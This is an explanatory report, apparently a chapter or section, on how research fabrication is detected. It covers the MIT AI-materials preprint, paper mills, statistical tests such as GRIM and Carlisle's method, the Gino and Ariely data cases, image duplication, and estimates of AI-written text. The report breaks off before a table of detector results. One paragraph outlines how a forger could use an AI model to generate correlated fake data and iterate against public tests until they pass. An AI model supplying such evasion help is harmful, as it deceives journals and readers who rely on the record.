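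In November 2024 a second-year PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) about AI and scientific discovery. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for finding new materials. The student reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The student submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

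*Controversial AI paper withdrawn after MIT investigation*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that a computer scientist questioned in January 2025 whether the laboratory existed and how the AI tool worked. Acemoglu and Autor could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. In May the university announced it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

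The economists had judged the paper as economics and found it impressive, but the decisive question required knowledge of industrial materials research. Few companies employ a thousand people to look for new materials, so someone familiar with the field could ask which company this was, what the tool did, and how anyone had counted the discoveries. Statistical checks might have found nothing, because a careful fabricator can make the tables consistent with each other. It is harder to invent a company that fits what specialists know about the industry.

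MIT's statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), mentions "the effects of misconduct" but gives no details of the review, citing student privacy laws and MIT's own policies. The public record therefore supports disregarding the paper but does not establish what the author did. MIT understood that only an author could request the preprint's withdrawal from arXiv, the server that hosted it. It directed the author to do so, and when the author did not, MIT wrote to arXiv itself.

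The episode took about six months, which is fast. The paper's fame helped. It was already part of discussions about AI and science, which was the reason Acemoglu and Autor gave for speaking publicly. An obscure paper with the same defects might never have had a reader who asked about the laboratory.

### How much goes undetected, and for how long

Surveys are the main way to estimate how much fabrication never comes to light. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. About 14% reported falsification by colleagues. Neither figure is the true rate, because people under-report their own offences and several witnesses may be describing the same colleague.

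The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which Gopalakrishna and colleagues published in 2022, produced higher estimates over a shorter period. Of the 6,813 academics who completed it, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified data. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of US scientists in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career researchers admitted falsifying data, also over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked, since Dutch scientists are unlikely to falsify data ten times as often as American ones.

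The Dutch survey used randomised response, a method in which chance determines some of the answers, so a "yes" does not prove that the respondent fabricated anything. Suppose each respondent rolls a die, and those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and the rest answer truthfully. If nobody has fabricated anything, 16.7% will still say "yes". If 4% have, the share rises to 1/6 + (2/3 × 4%), or 19.3%. The researchers know the odds, so they can calculate the 4% from the 19.3%.

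People have less reason to lie under this method, but the estimate depends on a difference of under three percentage points. A few respondents who misread the instructions could produce much of that difference. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and they may have been more honest than the rest or more interested in the subject. A few per cent of researchers over a career is a reasonable reading of the surveys, but they can't support a more precise estimate. They also count people rather than papers, so they don't show what share of the literature is false.

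When fabricated research is discovered, it has usually been in print for years. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 biomedical papers retracted for any reason and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and about 24 for later ones. The drop is partly an illusion, because a 2013 study could not include a 2010 paper that would take ten years to retract.

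Retractions can still come years after publication. In October 2026 the journal *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retracted 13 papers published between 2019 and 2023, citing suspicious changes of authorship and irrelevant citations. A former editor-in-chief had written four of them, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026).

Some of the delay comes after someone reports a problem. Richardson and colleagues collected 2,213 papers that readers had publicly flagged for sharing images with other papers, and journals had retracted only 34% of them.

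### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that produces manuscripts, often with invented data, and sells places on the author list. It has no laboratory and often no colleagues who might feel betrayed and report the fraud. But it has to keep its costs low, so it reuses material, which people can detect.

Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023) describes an alleged scheme that took bulk orders from researchers through a website. According to the tipster, the organisers then offered dozens or even hundreds of journals a special issue, a themed collection with its own guest editors. If a journal accepted, members of the scheme could become the guest editors and handle the peer review of their own product. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, in which between 2% and 46% looked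 suspect, depending on the journal.

One trace that fabricated research can leave is the "tortured phrase", a term that Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) introduced in *Tortured phrases*. Someone copies a published passage and runs it through software that replaces words with synonyms to evade plagiarism checkers. The software also replaces words within technical terms, producing phrases that no competent specialist would write, even in a second language: "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise".

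Cabanac and colleagues searched the literature for 30 such phrases and found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Many papers also had nearly the same submission, revision and acceptance dates as others. One such group contained 30 papers, and genuine peer review rarely keeps that many on the same schedule.

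Cabanac's team then built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches for known tortured phrases and passes the matches to a person. The human check matters because some papers only quote the phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about tortured phrases in data visualisation papers, quotes so many that its author expected the software to flag it too. Publishers still act on these flags years later. In 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, one of which had turned "smart grids" into "savvy lattices", according to Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026).

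A tortured phrase is good evidence of disguised copying, but it does not prove that the data are false or that a chatbot wrote the text. Retraction Watch points out that such phrases predate today's AI tools.

A paper mill can use one study as a template and sell it many times, changing the molecule and the disease. This works best in fields with many interchangeable molecules. Richardson and colleagues compared similar areas of RNA biology and found that retractions peaked at about 4% of papers on long noncoding RNAs, but were about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Rates of correction for ordinary errors were similar across these areas, so closer scrutiny alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

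They also mapped which of their 2,213 flagged papers shared images with each other. The papers fell into clusters, and those in a cluster tended to appear in the same few years with the same publishers. This pattern fits a supplier producing a batch of papers from one stock of images and placing them where it could get them published. Individual cheats copying images independently would have left a more scattered pattern.

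*PLOS ONE*, a very large journal, names the editor who handled each paper. In 2022 its staff were looking into about 50 papers when they noticed that the same authors and editors kept appearing. Within a month the investigation had grown to more than 300 submissions, about 100 of them already published, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022).

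Richardson and colleagues turned this observation into a test. About one *PLOS ONE* paper in 400 has been retracted, so an editor who accepted 100 papers would be expected to have about 0.25 retractions on average. The researchers calculated this expected number for each of 18,329 editors, adjusting for the years in which each had worked, and then calculated how likely the actual number was to occur by chance. Among so many editors, some would have unusually many retractions by chance alone, so the researchers set the threshold such that 5% of flagged editors were expected to be false alarms.

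Forty-five of the journal's editors were flagged for retractions or for critical comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They made up 0.25% of its editors and had handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted.

Retractions are concentrated among these editors partly because the researchers chose many of them for their retractions, and partly because a journal that finds one bad paper will naturally check the same editor's others. An editor with many retractions may also be careless or unlucky rather than corrupt. But carelessness does not explain why one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to each other.

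The case of the journal *Bioengineered* shows that a publisher can be slow to act even on a strong pattern of warning signs. In 2021 its editors noticed a jump in submissions and several requests to change the authors of papers already submitted, which suggests that someone was selling authorship. The journal retracted 86 papers between January 2022 and May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup*.

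Much of the pressure came from sleuths, people who look for misconduct without any official role. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, became one almost by accident. He and a colleague were reviewing animal studies of brain injury when they noticed that nearly every treatment had been tested only once, and then that papers were reusing each other's images, according to Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (2025). Aquarius later led a check of about 900 papers in the journal *Bioengineered* and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of them, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

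The publisher, Taylor & Francis, stopped taking submissions to *Bioengineered* in July 2025 and marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation. In October 2026, five years after the editors first became suspicious, the journal retracted another 119, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for the scientific literature. They acknowledge that some of that growth may reflect sleuths looking harder. Even so, journals are retracting papers too slowly to catch up.

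### Which routes weaken when AI does the work

Stapel's students received a finished dataset and had no way of knowing how he got it. A researcher who asks an AI agent to run an experiment can easily end up in the same position. The agent may well have done the work honestly, but the researcher sees only a table and a report.

Replacing human assistants with AI agents weakens insider reporting more than the other routes to detection. Human assistants notice things that don't appear in the paper, such as questionnaires still in their box or a machine that nobody booked. If one person runs a project with a team of agents, there may be no colleague to notice and report misconduct. The agents' logs could partly replace these observations if someone keeps and reads them.

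High output has also lost most of its value as a warning. A paper every eight days was extraordinary for a physicist in 2001. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once and withdrew three of them a day later. Readers can tell from the number that AI did the work, which OpenAI had not hidden, but not which manuscripts are wrong. Volume is now a practical problem for anyone who must check papers, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for the same week included news of a cap on preprints at arXiv.

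Tortured phrases will become rarer in new papers, because a chatbot asked to reword a passage about random forests will normally keep the term. It can also word each paper built from a template differently. Traces of how paper mills do business should last longer, because a mill still has to sell authorship, change author names after submission and find a cooperative editor, however it produces the text.

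Replication may become more useful. Schön's critics could not rerun his experiments because the devices were gone and the equipment no longer performed as he had described. Much of what AI agents do takes place entirely on computers, so another team can repeat it with little effort if it has the code, the data and the same version of the model. An outside reader can also ask whether the experiment could have run as described, with that model, in that time and on that much computing power. A similar question discredited the MIT paper. Both checks depend on access to these details, so they are hard to do when a company publishes only a summary of its agents' work.

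## Testing data, statistics and images for fabrication

Forensic tests can check whether a suspect paper's numbers and images could have come from the study it describes. Each test relies on something that must be true if the work is real. For example, whole numbers add up to whole numbers, and photographs of different cells do not match. Most of the tests need only the paper or its data file, so an outsider can run them without the authors' help. A failed test usually shows that something is wrong with the report, but it seldom shows whether it was deliberate, and even less often who was responsible.

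### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest test needs only a mean and a sample size. Its inventors, Nick Brown and James Heathers, called it GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.47. Their ratings would have to add up to 69.4, but whole numbers can only add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can have a mean of 3.47.

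With 20 people, possible means are 0.05 apart, so only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur. Someone who makes up a mean without doing the arithmetic has about an 80% chance of picking an impossible one. With 50 people the chance falls to 50%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect a made-up one. Questionnaires with several items weaken the test in the same way, because averaging five answers from each of 20 people is like averaging 100 answers.

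Impossible averages often have ordinary explanations. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the authors averaged 19 answers, and 66 divided by 19 is 3.47. Authors also mistype numbers or forget to mention that they allowed half points.

Allard recounts that Brown and Heathers found 71 psychology articles they could test with GRIM, and that about half (36) reported at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. GRIM is evidently good at finding mistakes, but since about half of the articles failed, it can't identify which are fraudulent and is most useful for deciding whose data to ask for.

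Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER test extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. If the answers are whole numbers, their squares must add up to a whole number. For 20 answers with a mean of 3.45, a standard deviation of 1.11 would require the squares to add up to between 261.2 and 261.7, and that range contains no whole number. GRIMMER helped uncover many impossible results in the work of the food researcher Brian Wansink.

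### Trial groups that are too similar

Reports of clinical trials usually include a baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and health before treatment. If the researchers assigned patients at random, differences in this table are due to chance, and statisticians know how large they tend to be. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, used this knowledge to build a test for fabrication.

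People who invent baseline tables often make the groups too similar, because they expect random groups to look alike. If patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years are randomly split into two groups of 50, the groups' mean ages will typically differ by a year or two. They will fall within a tenth of a year of each other only about 4% of the time. One such match could be chance, but the probability that five unrelated measurements all match that closely is about one in ten million.

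Carlisle's method calculates a p-value for each row of the table, the probability that chance would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one reported. Across properly randomised trials, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean the groups are too similar, and too many near 0 mean they are too different.

Honest trials can fail these tests. Some deliberately balance their groups, which makes them more alike than chance would. Height and weight are correlated, so a match on both is weaker evidence of fabrication than two independent matches. If a paper mistakenly reports standard errors as standard deviations, its groups look far too different, because the standard error is much smaller.

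In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 published trials. The trials it flagged included a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its investigators then discovered that one site had assigned whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a diet. This was a real flaw, but it did not involve invented patients. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version.

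False data are much easier to detect in individual patient records than in summary data. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), Carlisle described 526 trials that the journal had received over about three years. He had only summary data for 373 trials, and judged that six (2%) contained false data. For the other 153, he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 67 (44%) contained false data. A spreadsheet can show the same run of values repeated for different patients, but the repetition is no longer visible once the values are averaged.

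The 44% is not an estimate for all trials, because the journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for spreadsheets. "False" was also Carlisle's own judgement, not the finding of an investigation. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the twentyfold difference, so editors who see only summary tables are probably missing most of the false data they receive.

### Two tampered studies in one paper about honesty

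The best-known checks of individual rows of data come from Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. Several concern Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely of Duke University, who both studied dishonesty. In 2012 they and three colleagues published a paper reporting that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom.

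One of its experiments used mileage reports from customers of The Hartford, an insurance company. In 2021 Data Colada's *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* presented evidence, mostly from anonymous researchers, that the data were fabricated. According to Science (2021), each apparently real odometer reading had a near-copy with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. The originals were in the font Calibri and the copies in Cambria.

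The Hartford said it had supplied data for about 3,700 policies, but the paper reported more than 13,000 (Fountain, 2023). NPR's *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?* reported that the company also said someone had altered its data after it sent them to Ariely. Ariely denies responsibility. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) report in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that emails and file metadata show the false data reached his co-authors from his computer. They conclude that none of those co-authors fabricated the data, but say they do not know for sure who did.

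Duke investigated for almost three years. Ariely (2024) wrote in *About the investigation of my work*, a statement that Duke approved for posting, that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but decided that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. Ethier (2026) reported in *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* that Duke has declined to confirm or detail the findings.

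A second experiment in the same paper had a different problem. Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing its data. Participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form, which they signed at the top, at the bottom or not at all. The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, except for eight rows that were duplicated or out of order. Those eight rows alone showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

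Excel files contain a hidden list called calcChain, which records the order in which the program calculates formulas. When someone moves a row, its formulas keep their old place in the list, so an investigator can work out where the row used to be. Participant 7 was in row 70, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, this row came between rows 3 and 4, which belonged to participants 3 and 10 in the group that did not sign. Since 7 falls between 3 and 10, somebody had probably moved the row from one group to the other. Uri and colleagues found similar signs for the other out-of-order rows they checked, although one had apparently moved only within its own group, and they could not explain why.

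CalcChain can show that a row moved, but not who moved it. Times Higher Education's *Star professor in research fraud case sues Harvard and accusers* reported that Gino's later lawsuit quoted an interview in which Simonsohn said of the suspected tampering, "My belief is that she did it. But there is no evidence."

Harvard had access to Gino's laptop, so its forensic expert could narrow down when the data were changed. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises the expert's report. A research assistant emailed Gino the data for 98 participants on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file the next evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many altered values. Nine days after that, the assistant sent Gino the same data again, still without the anomalies.

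Harvard also alleges a cover-up. In 2023 Gino announced that she had found a file that matched the published results, and said that Harvard should have used it. The date inside the Excel file was September 2023, but the laptop's operating system dated it to July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the system's, so the system's date should never be earlier. Harvard's expert concluded that someone had backdated the file by hand. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that neither she nor anyone acting for her fabricated or destroyed evidence.

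### A forensic guess checked against the original data

Outsiders who try to work out how someone altered a dataset rarely learn whether they were right. They did learn this for a 2020 study by Gino and two co-authors. In the study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, then rated how "dirty" a networking event made them feel. The paper reported that ratings were highest among those who wrote about duties and lowest among those who wrote about hopes.

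The bloggers had only the posted data. Among people who wrote about duties, surprisingly few had answered 1 to all seven questions, and surprisingly many had answered all 2s or all 3s. The bloggers suspected that someone had changed many of the rows of 1s to 2s or 3s, and had changed very high ratings to 1s among people who wrote about hopes.

Harvard could check because the original answers were still in Gino's account with the survey company Qualtrics. A forensic firm hired by Harvard compared them with the posted file and found 104 participants whose ratings differed. In the duties group, 58 rows of 1s had become rows of 2s and 18 had become rows of 3s, while 12 other participants' ratings had risen further. According to *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024), the reported effect exists only in the altered file. The outsiders had correctly inferred both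 kinds of change in this study, but they could not have proved it without the Qualtrics file.

Harvard's internal investigation concluded that Gino's research was based on falsified data, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies ever falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers in 2023. A judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024 (Poets & Quants, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada*), and in November 2026 the same judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims still before him.

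Chavez (2026) points out in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that the ruling did not decide whether Gino committed misconduct. The judge wrote that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". Gino has asked him to reconsider her contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she argues Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of supplying a falsified dataset, is still pending.

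Journals have retracted all four papers the bloggers first complained about. In November 2026, *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) alleged fraud in a fifth, a 2011 article on leadership that Gino wrote with Adam Grant and David Hofmann.

### The deadlines paper

In 2002 Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published an influential paper reporting that people do better work with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they set themselves or a single deadline at the end. Kyle Hyndman, then a PhD student, asked for the data in 2006 and received spreadsheets from Ariely's email account. Hyndman gave the spreadsheets to Data Colada in 2023.

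In one experiment, 60 people each proofread three documents. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) compared the original data with a replication by Hyndman and Bisin.

| What they checked | Original data | What they would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect on corrections | 2.5 standard deviations | Much less; the height gap between men and women is about 1.8 |
| People in the last-day group with the same three scores as another member | 18 of 20 | Few or none |
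| Correlation between scores on different documents | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90, as in the replication |
| Time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | About 85%, as in the replication |

Each anomaly might have an innocent cause, but it is hard to find one that explains them all. Someone could have pasted the same ten rows twice by accident, which would explain the matching scores but not the low correlations. Scrambling the columns could have lowered the correlations, but it would also have separated the matching scores. Neither accident explains why people estimating their time hardly ever gave a round number.

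The other experiment compared the grades of students who had fixed deadlines with those of students who set their own. Every final grade in the fixed-deadline group followed a simple formula. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) applied that formula to the 49 students who had set their own deadlines and reproduced 36 of their grades exactly. The remaining 13 grades differed from the formula by whole numbers, such as 10 points up or 20 points down, and 12 of those 13 differences favoured the experiment's hypothesis.

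A teacher may adjust grades for good reasons, so this alone did not prove fraud. But a 2001 draft of the paper was still online, and it reported a statistic of 2.92 for the gap between the groups instead of 3.03. The recalculated grades give 2.92 and the grades in the spreadsheet give 3.03, so somebody had changed the grades after the authors first submitted the paper. Wertenbroch still had the journal's reviews from 2001, in which a reviewer had asked for the analysis that depended on the changes.

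The bloggers sent their findings to the authors on July 20, 2026. Wertenbroch asked for a retraction three days later, and *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. The editor said the failed replication alone would not have been grounds for considering retraction. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, called the evidence of tampering "convincing" in *Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*.

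Ariely also accepts that the data cannot be trusted. He wrote in *An Update* (Ariely, 2026) that he could not answer the questions about the data from his surviving records or his memory. The files list "Dan Ariely" as the last person to save them, but that does not prove who changed the grades, and the bloggers do not name anyone.

### Copied images

Biologists often present results as photographs, for example of cells under a microscope or of a Western blot, on which proteins appear as dark bands. Like the noise in Schön's graphs, photographs of different samples should never match in detail. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Elisabeth Bik looked for such matches in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, and her co-authors, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, checked what she found. All three agreed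 that 3.8% of the papers contained problematic images.

A researcher with hundreds of similar files may have put the wrong one in a figure by mistake. This is plausible when the same picture appears twice unchanged, but much less so when the second copy is rotated, stretched or partly retouched. Bik and her colleagues saw signs of deliberate manipulation in at least half of the problematic papers. The 3.8% is probably an underestimate of duplication, because Bik checked the images by eye and could not compare every one with those in other papers.

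In a later study of 960 papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, the same team and the journal's editors found duplicated images in 59. The journal corrected 41 and retracted five. Most duplications that editors follow up may therefore be correctable mistakes, although a correction does not prove the original error was unintentional.

Publishers now use software for much of this work. It cuts each figure into separate images and picks out distinctive details that survive rotation, resizing or a change of contrast. It then searches for the same arrangement elsewhere in the paper or in a database of published images. A person has to review the matches, because some are legitimate. For example, two panels may show the same cells at different magnifications, or the authors may have reused a control image and said so.

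### Fakes made by AI

In November 2023 a group of Italian eye surgeons showed that a chatbot could fabricate clinical trial data. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for data comparing two kinds of cornea transplant and told it which operation should do better. It produced records for 300 patients in which that operation did better, although genuine trials had found similar results for the two.

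*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, biostatisticians at the University of Manchester, to examine the file. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Eyesight before the operation did not correlate with eyesight afterwards, and an improbable number of ages ended in 7 or 8. The model had produced plausible columns without the relationships between them found in real patient data. Data Colada later found the same problem in the proofreading data.

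These flaws appear in careless fakes and are easy to fix. A forger can ask a current model to write a simulation in which each patient has an underlying state of health, so measurements before and after the operation correlate. It can also round people's time estimates and leave some values missing. Because the tests are public, the forger can run them and revise the data until it passes.

GRIM would find nothing because the forger calculates the means from a complete, though invented, dataset. Carlisle's test would also find nothing if the simulation assigned its patients at random. Both tests catch people who write down numbers without generating the data behind them, which forgers no longer need to do because AI can generate the data.

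Image screening has a similar gap, because duplication software looks for an earlier copy and a newly generated image has none. Human judgement is a weak substitute. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024), Jan Hartung and colleagues asked more than 800 people to tell real microscope images of tissue from generated ones. People without experience of such images classified about 55% correctly, barely better than guessing, and experts about 69%. An editor who relied on experts like these would accuse many honest authors.

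*The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science and what we can do about it* (2025) reports a survey of 250 scientists, who had difficulty telling AI-generated images of tiny engineered structures from real ones. Materials scientists may find this harder than pathologists do, because images of scattered particles lack the anatomical details that a generator could get wrong.

Software can detect generated images better than people can because image generators leave faint statistical patterns in the pixels. In *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images* (2022), Sara Mandelli and colleagues identified generated blots with good accuracy, using detectors trained without any generated blots. In 2024 Proofig, a company that sells image-screening software, said its detector caught 98% of generated microscope images and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of real ones.

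Those figures come from the company's own tests. If they held in practice, journals could screen every submission with few false alarms, but a detector may do worse on images from generators it was not trained on. Authors also routinely resize and compress images when they prepare figures, which can weaken the patterns. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that an image is real, especially if the forger had access to the same software.

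### What a realistic fake still has to match

Specialists can check a paper against physical limits, including ones that a forger did not know about. For example, a microscope cannot resolve details below a certain size, and a chemical reaction cannot yield more material than went into it. These checks work best on ambitious claims, because ordinary results and measurements may not come near any physical limit.

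Raw files are harder to fake than finished figures because a forger has to make many more details agree. An editor can ask for the uncropped blot or the microscope's original file, which records the instrument and its settings. Investigators look for mismatches like the one between the two dates on the disputed Excel file in Gino's case.

The strongest evidence in the cases above came from records that someone else held or that the published paper did not include. The Hartford knew how many policies it had supplied, Qualtrics still had the original survey answers, and Wertenbroch had kept the reviews from 2001. A better forgery would not have changed these records. An AI model could easily have produced 13,000 odometer readings with realistic noise and a single font, but The Hartford would still have had a record of sending about 3,700.

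A clinical trial involves a hospital, an ethics committee and a pharmacy, each with its own files, so an investigator can ask the pharmacy how many doses it dispensed. But an experiment that one person runs on one computer may leave no records anywhere else, unless someone arranged beforehand to keep a copy.

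## Identifying AI-written text

Journals and conferences often look for AI use in a paper's wording, because they have the text even when they lack the data, code and logs. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much of a literature AI helped to write, without identifying a single AI-written paper. Judging whether AI wrote a particular paper is harder. The best detectors now reliably separate untouched human prose from fully generated prose, but they make more mistakes on human prose that AI has polished, and many rules allow such polishing.

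### Estimating the AI share of a literature

Language models overuse certain words. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) compared AI-generated abstracts with human ones and found that "delve", "underscores" and "intricacies" were among the words most typical of AI. People use these words too, so one "delve" doesn't prove that AI wrote a text, but a sudden rise in their use across a million papers is harder to explain without AI.

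Researchers can use that rise to estimate the percentage of AI text by treating the literature as a mixture of human and AI writing. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 2% of human abstracts and 20% of AI-generated ones. If it appears in 11% of this year's abstracts, a half-and-half mixture fits best, because 11 is midway between 2 and 20. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives in their abstracts at once. For any AI share α, each word's expected frequency is (1 − α) × its human frequency + α × its AI frequency. They chose the α that made the observed words most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation.

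The weak point of this method is its estimate of how often AI uses each word. Researchers get that estimate by asking a model to write sample texts, and different models and prompts produce different words. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two teams using this method estimated AI use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%.

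Their own method, which counts excess vocabulary, needs no AI samples. They took 379 marker words that had become unusually common by 2024 and projected each word's trend from 2018–2022 forward, to estimate how often people would have used it without chatbots. The word "these" should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. AI can only have added "these" to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which is 67% of them. Even if AI put the word into every abstract it touched, it must have touched at least 17/67, or 25%. In general:

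AI share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Counting papers that contain a single word gives a low minimum for the share written with AI, because AI doesn't use that word every time. Holzwarth and colleagues instead counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error. Nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of these words, so they use the minimum as their estimate of the share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the estimate was within two percentage points of it.

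By December 2025, an estimated 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI help somewhere in the main text, including papers where AI did only light editing. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

Older estimates are much lower, partly because they used only the gap between observed and expected frequency (17% in the example of "these"). *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) introduced that approach, and studies using it put AI use in 2024 at 12% to 16%. The newer method gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers in the same year. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) also relies on frequency gaps, so its figure of 26.9% of abstracts in 2025 is probably too low.

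The 89% estimate depends on the projected trend, which becomes less reliable every year. It could be too high, because people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, or too low, because authors who know about "delve" may delete it. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing help, which suggests that the estimate is at least roughly right.

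None of these methods provides enough evidence to accuse an individual. Of every 100 abstracts in December 2025, about 50 contained "these", and about 33 of those would have contained it anyway. Nobody can tell from the count which 17 are the extra ones.

### How a detector scores one document

A detector classifies a single text as human or AI-written. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI prose tends to be more predictable than human prose. The leading commercial detectors are classifiers trained on huge collections of human texts, each paired with an AI-generated "mirror". Because both texts in a pair have the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in style.

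Pangram, the detector used in most of the recent disputes, splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A document that scores 100% may therefore still contain some human sentences within the flagged windows. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text.

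Early detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy, and researchers found that year that detectors disproportionately flagged people writing English as a second language (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026, *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*). Those results don't show how well current detectors perform.

### Independent tests of current detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited four detectors, three of them commercial. It proposes that an institution first decide what share of human writing it is willing to flag by mistake, for example 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that error rate. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Pangram was the only detector that met strict limits on the study's main measures for text from all four AI models tested. The researchers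 recommend regular audits because models, detectors and evasion tools keep changing.

The most useful test of AI detectors for research used peer reviews. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, too early for a chatbot to have helped write them. They had language models polish these reviews, expand their main points into new reviews, or write reviews from the reviewed papers alone. They then ran five detectors on the reviews. The table gives the share that the two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder version of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

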